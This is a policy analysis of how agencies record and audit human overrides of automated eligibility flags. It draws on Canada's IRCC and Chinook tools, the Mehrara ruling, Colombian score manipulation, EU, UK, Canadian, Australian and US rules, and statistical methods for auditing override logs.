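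IRCC has some good safeguards. Lawyers, policy experts and migration officers review the rules before the department uses them. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department also sends officers a percentage of the applications that the software selects for approval, for a full review. These independent decisions are valuable because the software would learn to repeat its own approvals if the department retrained it on them.

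*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's official impact assessment of the visitor-visa system. The assessment describes a process for logging overrides. It also states that officers will not see the triage rules or the system's analysis, which should reduce automation bias. Many of the supporting materials are not public, as the assessment notes, and this makes it harder for outsiders to check how the safeguards work in practice.

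Outside experts at Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and endorsed retraining it every three months. This keeps the model up to date, but it can also feed officers' recent mistakes back into it sooner. IRCC checks whether the tools' results are consistent with a full human review. A tool that had learned a prejudice from officers could pass this check if the reviewers shared that prejudice.

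### Changing the answers instead of the result

Input adjustment hides errors differently, because the original flag may disappear. Suppose officers make 150 of their 180 good corrections by changing an answer and running the tool again, and the software keeps only the last run. The files will contain 850 flags for refusal, 150 of them wrong, and 50 overrides, 30 of them right.

The tool's error rate will appear to be about 18 per cent when it is 30, and the override rate will fall from 20 per cent to 6. The officers will also look less competent. Only 60 per cent of their recorded overrides will be right, compared with 90 per cent when they recorded them all, because most of their correct changes no longer count as overrides. The agency will still refuse 800 people, 120 of them wrongly.

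In Colombia, false answers became so common that economists could see them in national data. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that determined who could receive subsidised health insurance. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education and family circumstances. Central government software turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor), and urban families qualified with a score of 47 or below. The urban data covered about 18 million people.

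Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal administrators a presentation and a pamphlet explaining how the software calculated the score. In 1998, far more people began to score just below the cut-off of 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to manipulate the answers, showed no such gap.

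The economists recalculated the scores from the stored answers. Most matched the recorded scores, and the recalculated scores had the same drop at 47, so in most municipalities nobody had typed a lower score over the real one. A few municipalities did have many zero scores that the answers could not have produced. Recalculation can reveal an overwritten score but not a false answer, because a score calculated from false answers still matches the recorded one.

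Some of the false answers were easy to spot for other reasons. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. The records all listed the same supervisor, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

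The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which fits the economists' theory that local politicians lowered scores to win votes. Some families reportedly cheated too, by hiding their possessions or borrowing children before an interview.

The study is strong evidence of manipulation but cannot identify every false record, because many people who scored 46 really were that poor. The pattern was visible because so many records were false and the cut-off was so precise. An officer who changed an answer for one applicant in fifty would probably leave no visible pattern. A saved history of the answers, with times and user names, would have helped show who changed which answers.

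Colombian politicians seeking votes had very different motives from an officer who deletes Mrs Doyle's daughter from the carer field to get Mrs Doyle enough help. But in both cases, the result is calculated correctly from a false answer. Australia's home-care assessors have the same incentive as the officer.

### Chinook's deleted notes

IRCC also uses Chinook, a tool separate from its visa triage models. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as an Excel-based tool that gathers an applicant's information from the department's main case system, uses no artificial intelligence, and does not make or recommend decisions. In a sample of overseas offices in 2020, it made processing 18 to 30 per cent more efficient. Officers can use it to process applications in batches, flag those they consider high or low risk, and draft refusal letters, according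 to The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*.

Officers can also type working notes in Chinook as they assess an application, but IRCC does not keep them. IRCC says that not storing client information in Chinook protects privacy, and that officers must record their decisions in the main system. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told a parliamentary committee that IRCC does not delete officers' decisions or their rationale. Neither statement contradicts the loss of the working notes.

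In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court considered whether this loss was unfair. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a degree in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic stopped it. She was admitted to a master's course in management in Canada and said she wanted the skills to set up a new workshop. A visa officer refused her a study permit, doubting that the course made sense for her career and that she would leave Canada afterwards. Mehrara argued that the court could not review the refusal properly without the notes and other material from Chinook. Her lawyers did not formally ask IRCC for this material because they thought none of it was left.

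Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she preferred her own view to Mehrara's detailed evidence. He rejected the arguments about Chinook. In his view, courts review an officer's final reasons, not the passing thoughts in working notes, and judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to consider every such thought. In this case, Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons were enough to show the mistake.

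A court can sensibly decide one person's case without reading the officer's notes, but an auditor may need to compare thousands of cases. Suppose officers often noted that an applicant had a convincing study plan, then refused the permit after seeing a warning on the file. Their final reasons might mention only the applicant's weak ties to home. Without the notes, an auditor could not tell that the warning had changed their minds. The department could keep the notes for auditors without making every judge read them.

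Chinook can also display *risk indicators*, which alert officers to trends or concerns that IRCC has identified. IRCC says experienced officers create them. Another possible source, described in evidence in *Mehrara*, is a separate tool that searches past applications for patterns linked to bad outcomes, such as a finding that the applicant misrepresented something. If officers had made such findings unfairly against one group, the tool could learn to treat similar people as risky, much as a retrained tool learns from wrong refusals.

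Justice Battista called the concerns about this data mining legitimate, although there was also evidence that any pattern was checked for bias before it became an indicator in Chinook. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. Battista warned that the missing material might matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators, and that IRCC's "systematic daily deletion" of it "may not reflect best practice".

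IRCC says that an indicator on an application appears in the notes in its main system, but it does not track the use of indicators overall. To find out how often officers approve applications despite a warning, someone would have to go through the individual files.

Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, review five Federal Court cases and conclude that the Court consistently requires applicants to connect Chinook to a specific error. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook something important. This rule prevents courts from cancelling decisions on the basis of speculation, but deleting material each day removes some of the evidence applicants would need to satisfy it.

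### What the applicant loses

In the worked example, 120 people who qualified for the benefit are refused it. An officer may have misjudged the evidence in some of these cases and accepted the flag without reading the application in others. If the agency sends everyone the same letter and keeps no other record, none of these people can find out whether an officer considered their evidence or just accepted the flag.

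Applicants who aren't given reasons may still have a legal right to appeal, but they don't know what reasoning to challenge. Someone whose form contains the wrong income needs to send a payslip, while someone whose officer misunderstood the rules needs a legal argument. An applicant who knows only the result has to guess, and may send evidence about the wrong issue or give up. The reviewer doesn't know the reasons either, and may end up deciding the case again. Mehrara could win because the officer had written down reasons that she could compare with her evidence.

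Das and colleagues also studied how applicants for Canadian visas discuss their cases on Reddit. One person described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada on the way to Japan, with a layover of about four hours. IRCC refused the friend a transit visa because their assets and finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stop and had more for the rest of the trip, and the person posting asked whether this was not enough. Other users compared cases to try to work out what officers wanted, and recommended evidence such as property records and letters from employers.

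Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and the post does not show whether software affected the refusal. IRCC says its officers make every refusal, so the friend could at least know that a person had made the decision. But the letter did not state how much money would have been enough, or what information the officer had seen.

In July 2025, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began sending officers' decision notes with some refusals of temporary-resident applications, according to its *Modernizing Immigration Refugees and Citizenship Canada System for Clients* (2025). This is an improvement because those applicants no longer have to request the officer's reasoning separately. But officers write these notes to explain a decision they have already reached, so the notes are not a substitute for the working notes in Chinook.

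An applicant would also benefit from knowing that an officer had overturned a favourable flag. A visa applicant who knew that the software had flagged them as meeting the conditions could ask what the officer had noticed. If nobody tells the applicant about the flag, it will look as though nothing in the process supported their case.

Discrimination is even harder for individuals to detect. A rural applicant in the worked example sees only their own refusal and cannot know that officers corrected 130 mistakes for urban applicants and 50 for rural ones. Lawyers in Canada have had trouble getting such information through the courts. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on *Mehrara*, concludes that critics of these technologies would do better to use access-to-information requests and campaign for new laws. But an access request will not help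 if the agency has deleted the record or never made one.

### Would a log prevent humane exceptions?

One objection to logging overrides is that it would make the agency's decisions easier to study but less humane. Some officers quietly help people whom the rules treat harshly. If they have to record each exception, a manager may notice the cost and tell them to stop, or the officers may decide that helping isn't worth the risk.

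If recording overrides discourages officers from making good ones, the loss could be considerable. Suppose a log discourages officers from making 40 of their 180 good overrides and ten of their 20 bad ones. The agency then refuses 50 more people, 40 of whom qualify for the benefit. It now refuses 850 people, 160 of them wrongly, and the share of refusals that are wrong rises from 15 to about 19 per cent.

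But the log also contains 140 good overrides, from which the agency may learn where the tool goes wrong. If developers use them to remove half of the 300 wrong flags, and officers still catch the same share of the rest, 80 people will be wrongly refused, compared with 120 before the log existed. If the agency only stores the log and doesn't fix the tool, 160 people will be wrongly refused.

Unrecorded overrides also depend on which officer handles the case and whom that officer feels sorry for. In the worked example, the 130 corrections for urban applicants might all have been made out of kindness, but they did not help the rural applicants whose cases had mistakes that nobody corrected. If one officer records that a carer's departure justifies more help, colleagues can give the same help to other people in Mrs Doyle's position.

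An unrecorded exception may not last. The California handbook *Case Documentation* notes that cases frequently move between offices and eligibility workers. A new worker who finds an unusually generous award with no explanation may take it for a mistake and reduce it. Recording the reason would help the applicant keep the award.

Agencies can make officers less afraid of recording exceptions by keeping the log from managers who control budgets and contracts, except when there is evidence of misconduct. They can also give officers clear authority to help in cases of hardship. Neither measure will protect an officer who breaks the law to help someone in desperate need. A log will probably prevent some of that help, but it will also make it harder for officers to break the law for their friends.

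## What law and official rules require to be recorded

Most agencies are free to keep an override log, but few laws plainly require one. Five questions help in comparing the rules: whether a human must be able to override the flag, whether the agency must log the override, whether anyone must give a reason, how long the agency must keep the record, and who may see it.

The rules differ in force as well as content. An applicant can usually go to court over a breach of a statute or regulation. A government directive binds officials, but it is mainly their superiors who enforce it. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law or what it considers good practice, and an agency may depart from that guidance at its own risk.

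### "Solely automated" decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing or cutting a benefit would have such an effect. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it.

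When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Benefit agencies usually rely on a law instead, and Article 22 then requires only that the law include suitable measures to protect people. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention as an example of such a measure, but the preamble isn't binding. A benefit applicant's right to human intervention therefore depends largely on national legislation, while a bank's customer has a firmer right under the GDPR itself.

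Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention override logs, but an agency that claims its decisions fall outside that article needs evidence that people really take part in them. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), treats a decision as solely automated if no meaningful human intervention took place. Records of what officers did are the obvious way to show meaningful intervention.

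This is awkward for applicants. The better an agency's evidence of human involvement, the less its applicants can rely on Article 22.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a score can itself be a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company explained its method in general terms but did not disclose how it weighted the factors. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

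The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court feared a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the lender did not know how the score was produced and SCHUFA, which did, would not have to explain it to the applicant.

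The ruling could affect public benefits. Suppose a national office scores applicants for housing and sends the scores to local councils, whose officers sign the decisions. If the officers nearly always follow the score, an applicant could argue that the national office had already made the decision. The argument is less certain here than in SCHUFA's case, which concerned a private contract. It would have to be adapted further if one agency both calculates the score and decides.

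The Court did not say how often someone must follow a score to draw strongly on it. Override data will therefore matter as evidence, but a low override rate alone would not show that officers failed to check the flags. An agency could defend itself much better if its officers had recorded their own assessments before seeing a flag, or if it could show what they checked before accepting it. Neither the GDPR nor the Court expressly requires such records.

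Rödl & Partner's *Personal data and “automated decisions”* describes a later ruling, of 27 February 2025, in which the Court weighed the right to an explanation of an automated decision against the protection of trade secrets. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit score. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had used their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

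That ruling would help a benefit applicant understand a flag, but not necessarily an officer's reason for overturning it. The applicant may be able to get that reason through the GDPR's general right of access to personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. An officer's written comments on Mrs Doyle's needs are similar.

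The GDPR sets no minimum period for keeping override records. Organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it, so an agency should decide in advance how long it needs these records for appeals and audits, and be able to justify that period.

### European guidance on meaningful intervention

The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the person assessing a case must consider all relevant factors, including those that the algorithm does not use. Arkansas's nurses after 2016 would probably not have met this standard, because they could not add hours for a need that the algorithm did not count.

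The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, lists common mistaken assumptions in its guidance, *TechDispatch Human Oversight* (2025). These include the beliefs that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means to override the system. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of the guidance, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), operators should also be able to act without fear of repercussions. The Australian health department's plan to raise unauthorised overrides with assessors' employers is hard to reconcile with this.

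In May 2026 the Supervisor followed this with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (EDPS, 2026), which describes human oversight as one important control among several. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the checklist covers logs, escalation procedures, appeals, and the authority to override, suspend or disregard an output. It also covers root-cause analysis after failures, which an agency would find difficult if its logs did not include reasons.

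None of this guidance creates a new legal duty, and the Supervisor has no power over a national benefits agency. But regulators and courts can use it to judge whether an agency's claims of human involvement are credible.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets more specific duties for high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. They apply to *providers*, which develop the systems, and to *deployers*, such as the agencies that use them.

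Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the agency to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, these articles set out the clearest duty in EU law to make overrides possible.

The duty to record overrides is much less clear. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. An override might be such an event, because a cluster of overrides can reveal a fault. But the article does not list overrides or require reasons for them. Its only detailed list of what to log is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, and that list includes the identity of the people who verified the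 results. There is no equivalent rule for benefits.

The software could also meet Article 12 without recording the override. Suppose one program calculates Mrs Doyle's level and an officer enters a different level in the agency's casework system. The first program's log ends with Level 2, and the second system's file contains only Level 3. Someone reconstructing the override has to match the two records, which may be difficult if they use different case numbers or the casework system has overwritten the answers.

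Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. This is short for benefit decisions. Some reviewers of Australia's unlawful payment cancellations had to reconstruct decisions more than three years later, when logs kept for only six months would have been gone.

Authorities that enforce the Act can ask for logs. Affected people have a narrower right under Article 86 to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies to decisions based on the system's output. If an officer overturns a favourable flag, the agency might argue that it did not base the refusal on the output, though the applicant could reply that the flag was still part of the procedure.

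The Act also has a large gap for public benefits, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A tool like Mrs Doyle's, with a fixed rule for each answer, would probably fall outside that definition, however important its flags were, though the GDPR would still apply.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously and rigorously assess whether human control works, because ineffective oversight may fail to protect people and could even leave them worse off. An agency can hardly do this for overrides without recording them. The AI Act requires agencies to give officers the power to override, but it does not plainly require a record of each override.

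### Canada's Directive

Canada comes closer to regulating the record itself. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is a mandatory policy for federal departments, not a statute, and the government enforces it through its own management powers. The Directive covers systems that replace an officer's decision and those that support it, even when the officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, which makes many decisions with software, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide by the software company Button.

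Departments rate each system's impact from Level I (little) to Level IV (very high). Under the 2023 version, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. That version required departments to document the decisions of automated systems, but it had no equivalent clause for the decisions of humans who overruled them.

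The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) addressed this omission by proposing that departments document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, then use them to find and correct problems. It also proposed that humans be able to override systems at every level. A department that refused someone a benefit at Level II or above would have to explain how officers had used the system's output. Mrs Doyle could then learn whether the officer had followed or rejected the flag.

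The government amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendments strengthened testing and monitoring, among other things, but its summary does not mention overrides. The draft is therefore good evidence of what officials wanted, but it does not prove that every clause became binding. Button reports that older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended Directive, and that human intervention remains mandatory from Level III.

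The Directive does not set a retention period for override records. Canada's Privacy Regulations require departments to keep personal information for at least two years after they last use it in a decision about the person, unless the person agrees to earlier disposal. People can request their personal information, which may include an officer's reason for an override.

### How the impact score treats an override log

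Departments set the impact level by completing a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. Departments must publish the final results.

The version of the tool in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on whether the department has a process to log overrides, but none on whether the log includes reasons. An earlier question on whether humans could override the system no longer appears, perhaps because officials expected the Directive to guarantee that they could.

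If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards that reduce risk, it deducts 15 per cent from its system's risk score, which can lower the system's level. For example, a system that scores 95 out of 169 for risk (56 per cent) is at Level III. The deduction lowers its score to about 81 (48 per cent), which is Level II. Points for logging overrides could therefore help move a system to a level where no human has to make the final decision.

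The deduction lowered the score from 54 to 46 in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* of a prototype assistant for staff who handle government employees' pay. The system was at Level II, so the rules then in force required a department that refused a client something to explain the system's role, its output and the main factors behind the decision.

### What one Canadian department answered

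Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a statistical model for handling unemployment benefit claims. When new information arrives about a claim, someone may have to recalculate the benefit. There have been about 300,000 recalculations each year since 2013, and there were more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained the model on old claims to predict whether the benefit would go up, go down or stay the same. It planned to close cases where the model predicted no change and prioritize the rest.

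The department rated the system at Level I. Its answers to an older version of the questionnaire included these.

| Question, in shortened form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can a human override the system's decisions? | Yes |
| Does the department have a process to log overrides? | Yes |
| Does the audit trail record all the system's recommendations or decisions? | Yes |
| Does it identify the version used for each decision? | Yes |
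| Does it show who an authorised decision-maker is? | No |
| Can the system produce reasons when required? | No |
| Can the audit trail help to produce a notice of the decision with reasons? | No |
| Do users have a way to give feedback on the system? | No |

The department earned full points on the override question (two points) and the logging question (one point), but its answers do not show whether an officer had to give a reason for an override or whether the officer's name was logged.

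The log may also contain few of the overrides that matter most. An officer must look at a case to overturn a prediction of no change, but the department planned to close these cases unless a random check selected one or the claimant asked about it. A claimant who didn't know a recalculation was pending would have little reason to ask.

The assessment gives an accuracy of 90 per cent for identifying claims with no change. If this means that nine in ten predictions of no change are right, closing 100,000 cases would leave about 10,000 people with a benefit rate that should have changed. It could instead mean that the model identifies nine in ten of the claims that need no change, which would not show how many of the closed cases were wrong. The department could use the random checks to estimate that number if it logged every check, including those that confirmed the prediction.

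### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Act gives organisations more freedom to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, but they must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

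The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. An agency needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority together with a substantial public interest. A solely automated decision about Mrs Doyle's care would almost certainly use health data, so the Act would loosen the rules less for her than for someone claiming a benefit based only on income.

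Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in making it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as such involvement. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has set out its view in draft guidance. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026, according to the technology consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Under the draft, a person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. An override button alone would therefore not satisfy the regulator if officers could not understand the flag or were afraid to use the button.

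*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two functions of human review in British law. Human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and the law can require an organisation to provide it. The report adds that other laws require human review and transparency for many decisions outside Article 22.

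Neither the data protection rules nor the Act specifically requires an agency to log an override or the reason for it. Social-security claimants can ask for a written statement of the reasons for a decision if their decision notice doesn't contain one, but the statement need not mention the flag. They can also request their personal data. As in the EU, data protection law sets no fixed retention period.

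### Australia after Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts partly by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six, the method would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they earned nothing, and could produce a debt they did not owe.

The Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and made two recommendations on automated decisions. The first asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The second asked it to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for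 fairness and bias.

Publishing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because an expert could have spotted the false assumption about income without seeing anyone's file. It would help less with overrides, because published code doesn't show how officers respond to its output. The proposed auditor would need case records to see this, but the recommendations did not specify an override log.

The government accepted the recommendations, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on a legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025. The consultation had not produced a general statute by the end of 2025. In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the health department had not followed the two recommendations. The finding therefore concerned promises about good administration more than breaches of a law on automation.

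The Australian Ombudsman's better-practice guide on automated decisions recommends a comprehensive audit trail that shows the key decision points, the version of the system and the authorised decision-maker. Several questions in Canada's assessment closely resemble those in the Australian guide. Canadian departments must publish their answers, whereas the Australian guide is advisory.

Australia's binding duties come from older and broader laws. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, people affected by many federal decisions can request a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence and the reasons. But the Act does not require agencies to let officers override a flag. Under Support at Home, for example, a person can have a right to reasons even when the main reason is that the officer had to accept the algorithm's result.

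The Archives Act 1983 prohibits officials from destroying federal records without authority, and the National Archives decides how long agencies must keep each kind of record. Officials may discard some minor material as part of normal administrative practice, so an agency should decide in advance that override reasons are part of the decision record rather than rough notes. People can request documents under freedom-of-information law. From 10 December 2026, agencies' privacy policies must describe certain automated decisions that use personal information, but these descriptions will not show how often officers overturn the decisions.

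### Notice, hearings and case files in the United States

In the United States, the strongest protection for people who lose benefits comes from the Constitution, which bars the government from taking their property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop welfare payments without first offering the recipient a hearing. The state had to give the recipient notice with its reasons and a chance to challenge the evidence. The decision-maker had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision.

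The Court did not require a prior hearing for every benefit. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, set out three considerations: how much the person could lose; how likely a mistaken decision is and how much another safeguard would help; and what that safeguard would cost the government. An override log would be useful evidence on the second, because if officers often corrected the same fault, a lawyer could argue that people whose officers had missed it needed a better chance to object.

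Due process gives people a way to challenge a result, but it does not guarantee that the officer who first handles a case can override a flag. A hearing may not help them much if the hearing officer must apply the same formula, although they could challenge the formula itself in a separate lawsuit.

Rules for particular programmes add more detailed duties. Under federal Medicaid regulations, a notice of an adverse decision must give the specific reasons for it, and the claimant may examine the case file before a hearing. The rules for SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food, come closest to requiring a useful override record, because states must document each case in enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether the decision was reasonable and accurate. States must also keep programme records for at least three years.

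An entry that said only "clinical judgement" would probably not meet the SNAP standard. The rule does not mention overrides, but it applies whether the officer accepted a flag, rejected it or never had one. This is useful because officers who disagree with the software do not have to document more than those who agree. The record may still be incomplete if the file supports the final amount but does not show what the algorithm first recommended.

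The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 gives federal agencies guidance on AI. It covers *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, including on their access to critical government services. Agencies must provide human oversight, monitor these systems, and offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies may waive some requirements.

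The memorandum binds federal agencies, but it gives applicants no right to sue if an agency breaches it. It does not generally bind the states, which run Medicaid and SNAP and make many of the decisions that matter most to poor and disabled people. It also does not expressly require agencies to log each override or record the reason for it.

### Five questions, six answers

The table covers duties that bind agencies, including Canada's internal Directive, but leaves out guidance.

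| Rules | Must a human be able to override? | Must the agency log it? | Must anyone give a reason? | How long must the record last? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | On request in contract and consent cases; for most benefits, national law decides | Not expressly | Not for the override itself | No fixed minimum | The applicant on request, and the regulator |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not expressly | The applicant can request an explanation of the decision | At least six months for automatic logs | Authorities; the applicant gets only an explanation |
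| Canada | A human makes the final decision from Level III | The 2024 draft proposed it; the assessment has a question on it | For refusals from Level II, but not specifically for overrides | Usually two years after last use | The applicant on request; the assessment is public |
| United Kingdom | On request, for significant solely automated decisions | Not expressly | For benefit decisions, at least on request | No fixed minimum in data protection law | The applicant on request, and the regulator |
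| Australia | No general duty | No general duty | On request, for many federal decisions | Depends on the type of record | The applicant on request, with exemptions |
| United States | No general duty, but many people can get a hearing | Not expressly | Yes, when an agency cuts or ends a benefit | Depends on the programme; three years for SNAP | The claimant, before a hearing |

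## How an agency audits its overrides

An agency that keeps an override log still has to find out which of the recorded decisions were right. In the earlier example, a tool flagged 1,000 applications for refusal and officers overturned 200 of the flags. A real agency could read both numbers from its log, but it would have to find out separately that 300 of the flags were wrong.

### Checking what officers accepted

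Auditors may want to start with the 200 overrides, since in each one an officer went against the system and spent public money. If they review them all, they will find that officers were right in 180 cases, or 90 per cent, and wrong in 20, where people are receiving a benefit they don't qualify for. But they won't find any wrong flags that officers missed, because those are all among the 800 flags that officers accepted. From this review alone, auditors can tell only that the tool was wrong between 180 and 980 times.

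Checking all 800 accepted flags would take a long time, so the auditors pick 100 at random for *blind re-review*, in which a second person decides the case without seeing the flag or the first decision. Suppose the reviewers would have granted the benefit in 15 of these cases. If 15 per cent of all 800 accepted flags were wrong, officers missed about 120 wrong flags. They caught another 180, or 60 per cent of the estimated total of 300.

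A different 100 files might have contained 11 errors or 20. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the number of files and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. With 15 errors in 100 files, the interval runs from 9.3 to 23.3 per cent, or roughly 74 to 186 of the 800 flags. The total number of wrong flags is therefore between about 254 and 366, and officers caught between 49 and 71 per cent of them. A sample of 400 files with 60 errors would narrow the estimate of missed flags to between 95 and 151, so halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many files. Even if reviewers found no errors in 100 files, there could be about 30 among the 800.

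Comparing groups takes even more files. In the version of the example where officers corrected mostly urban cases, 5.6 per cent of urban refusals and 22.7 per cent of rural ones were wrong. A sample of 50 files from each group might contain three urban errors and 11 rural ones, which gives intervals of about 2 to 16 per cent for urban refusals and 13 to 35 per cent for rural ones. The auditors would have reason to suspect a difference but little idea of its size.

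The reviewers can also be wrong. Suppose they spot 90 per cent of wrong decisions but mistakenly reverse 5 per cent of right ones. If only 2 per cent of accepted flags are wrong, they will report 6.7 per cent as wrong, more than three times the true figure. The agency can reduce these errors by having two people review each file separately and a third settle disagreements.

To keep the review blind, someone has to remove the refusal letter and any note that mentions the recommendation. The agency should also mix overrides with accepted flags, because a reviewer who knows that every file is an override knows what the first officer decided.

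A more serious weakness is that reviewers usually see only the file. A reviewer would probably confirm Level 2 in Mrs Doyle's case, because nobody had written down that her daughter was leaving. File reviews therefore miss many of the errors that officers are best placed to correct. Reviewers could phone or visit a smaller sample of applicants, though they would have to separate what was true at the time of the decision from what has changed since.

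The 1,000 flags don't include people the tool should have flagged but didn't, so the agency also needs a random sample of unflagged cases to find them.

### Patterns in the log

Re-review takes staff time, but software can search the whole log every month for patterns that deserve a closer look.

Auditors can compare override rates between officers, offices and groups of applicants. Some differences will be due to chance. Suppose 20 equally good officers each review 50 flags and have a 20 per cent chance of overturning any one of them. Each will overturn ten on average, but there is about an even chance that at least one officer will overturn fewer than five or more than 16. Other differences come from the cases. An office near a hospital may see more applicants whose needs have just changed, so its officers should override more often. The comparison is fairest between officers who receive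 cases at random. Even then, auditors can use the comparison only to decide whose files to sample next.

When many overrides give the same reason, such as a carer's departure, they suggest a faulty rule or a missing field. But a cluster can also develop because officers have learned which reason supervisors approve without questions, so someone has to read the evidence behind a few of the overrides. Looking for clusters also won't reveal faults that officers don't notice. Polish clerks, for instance, accepted almost every profile from an algorithm that departed from the legislation.

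Appeals give the agency a second decision on a case without extra auditing, but the results depend on who appeals. Blind re-review can show how many wrongful refusals are never appealed. If three of the 15 wrongly refused people in the sample had appealed, the auditors might assume that one in five such people appeals, and multiply the number of successful appeals by five to estimate the total number of wrongful refusals. But with only 15 people, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 45 per cent. Appeals also will not reveal any of the 20 mistaken overrides, because those overrides all favoured the applicant.

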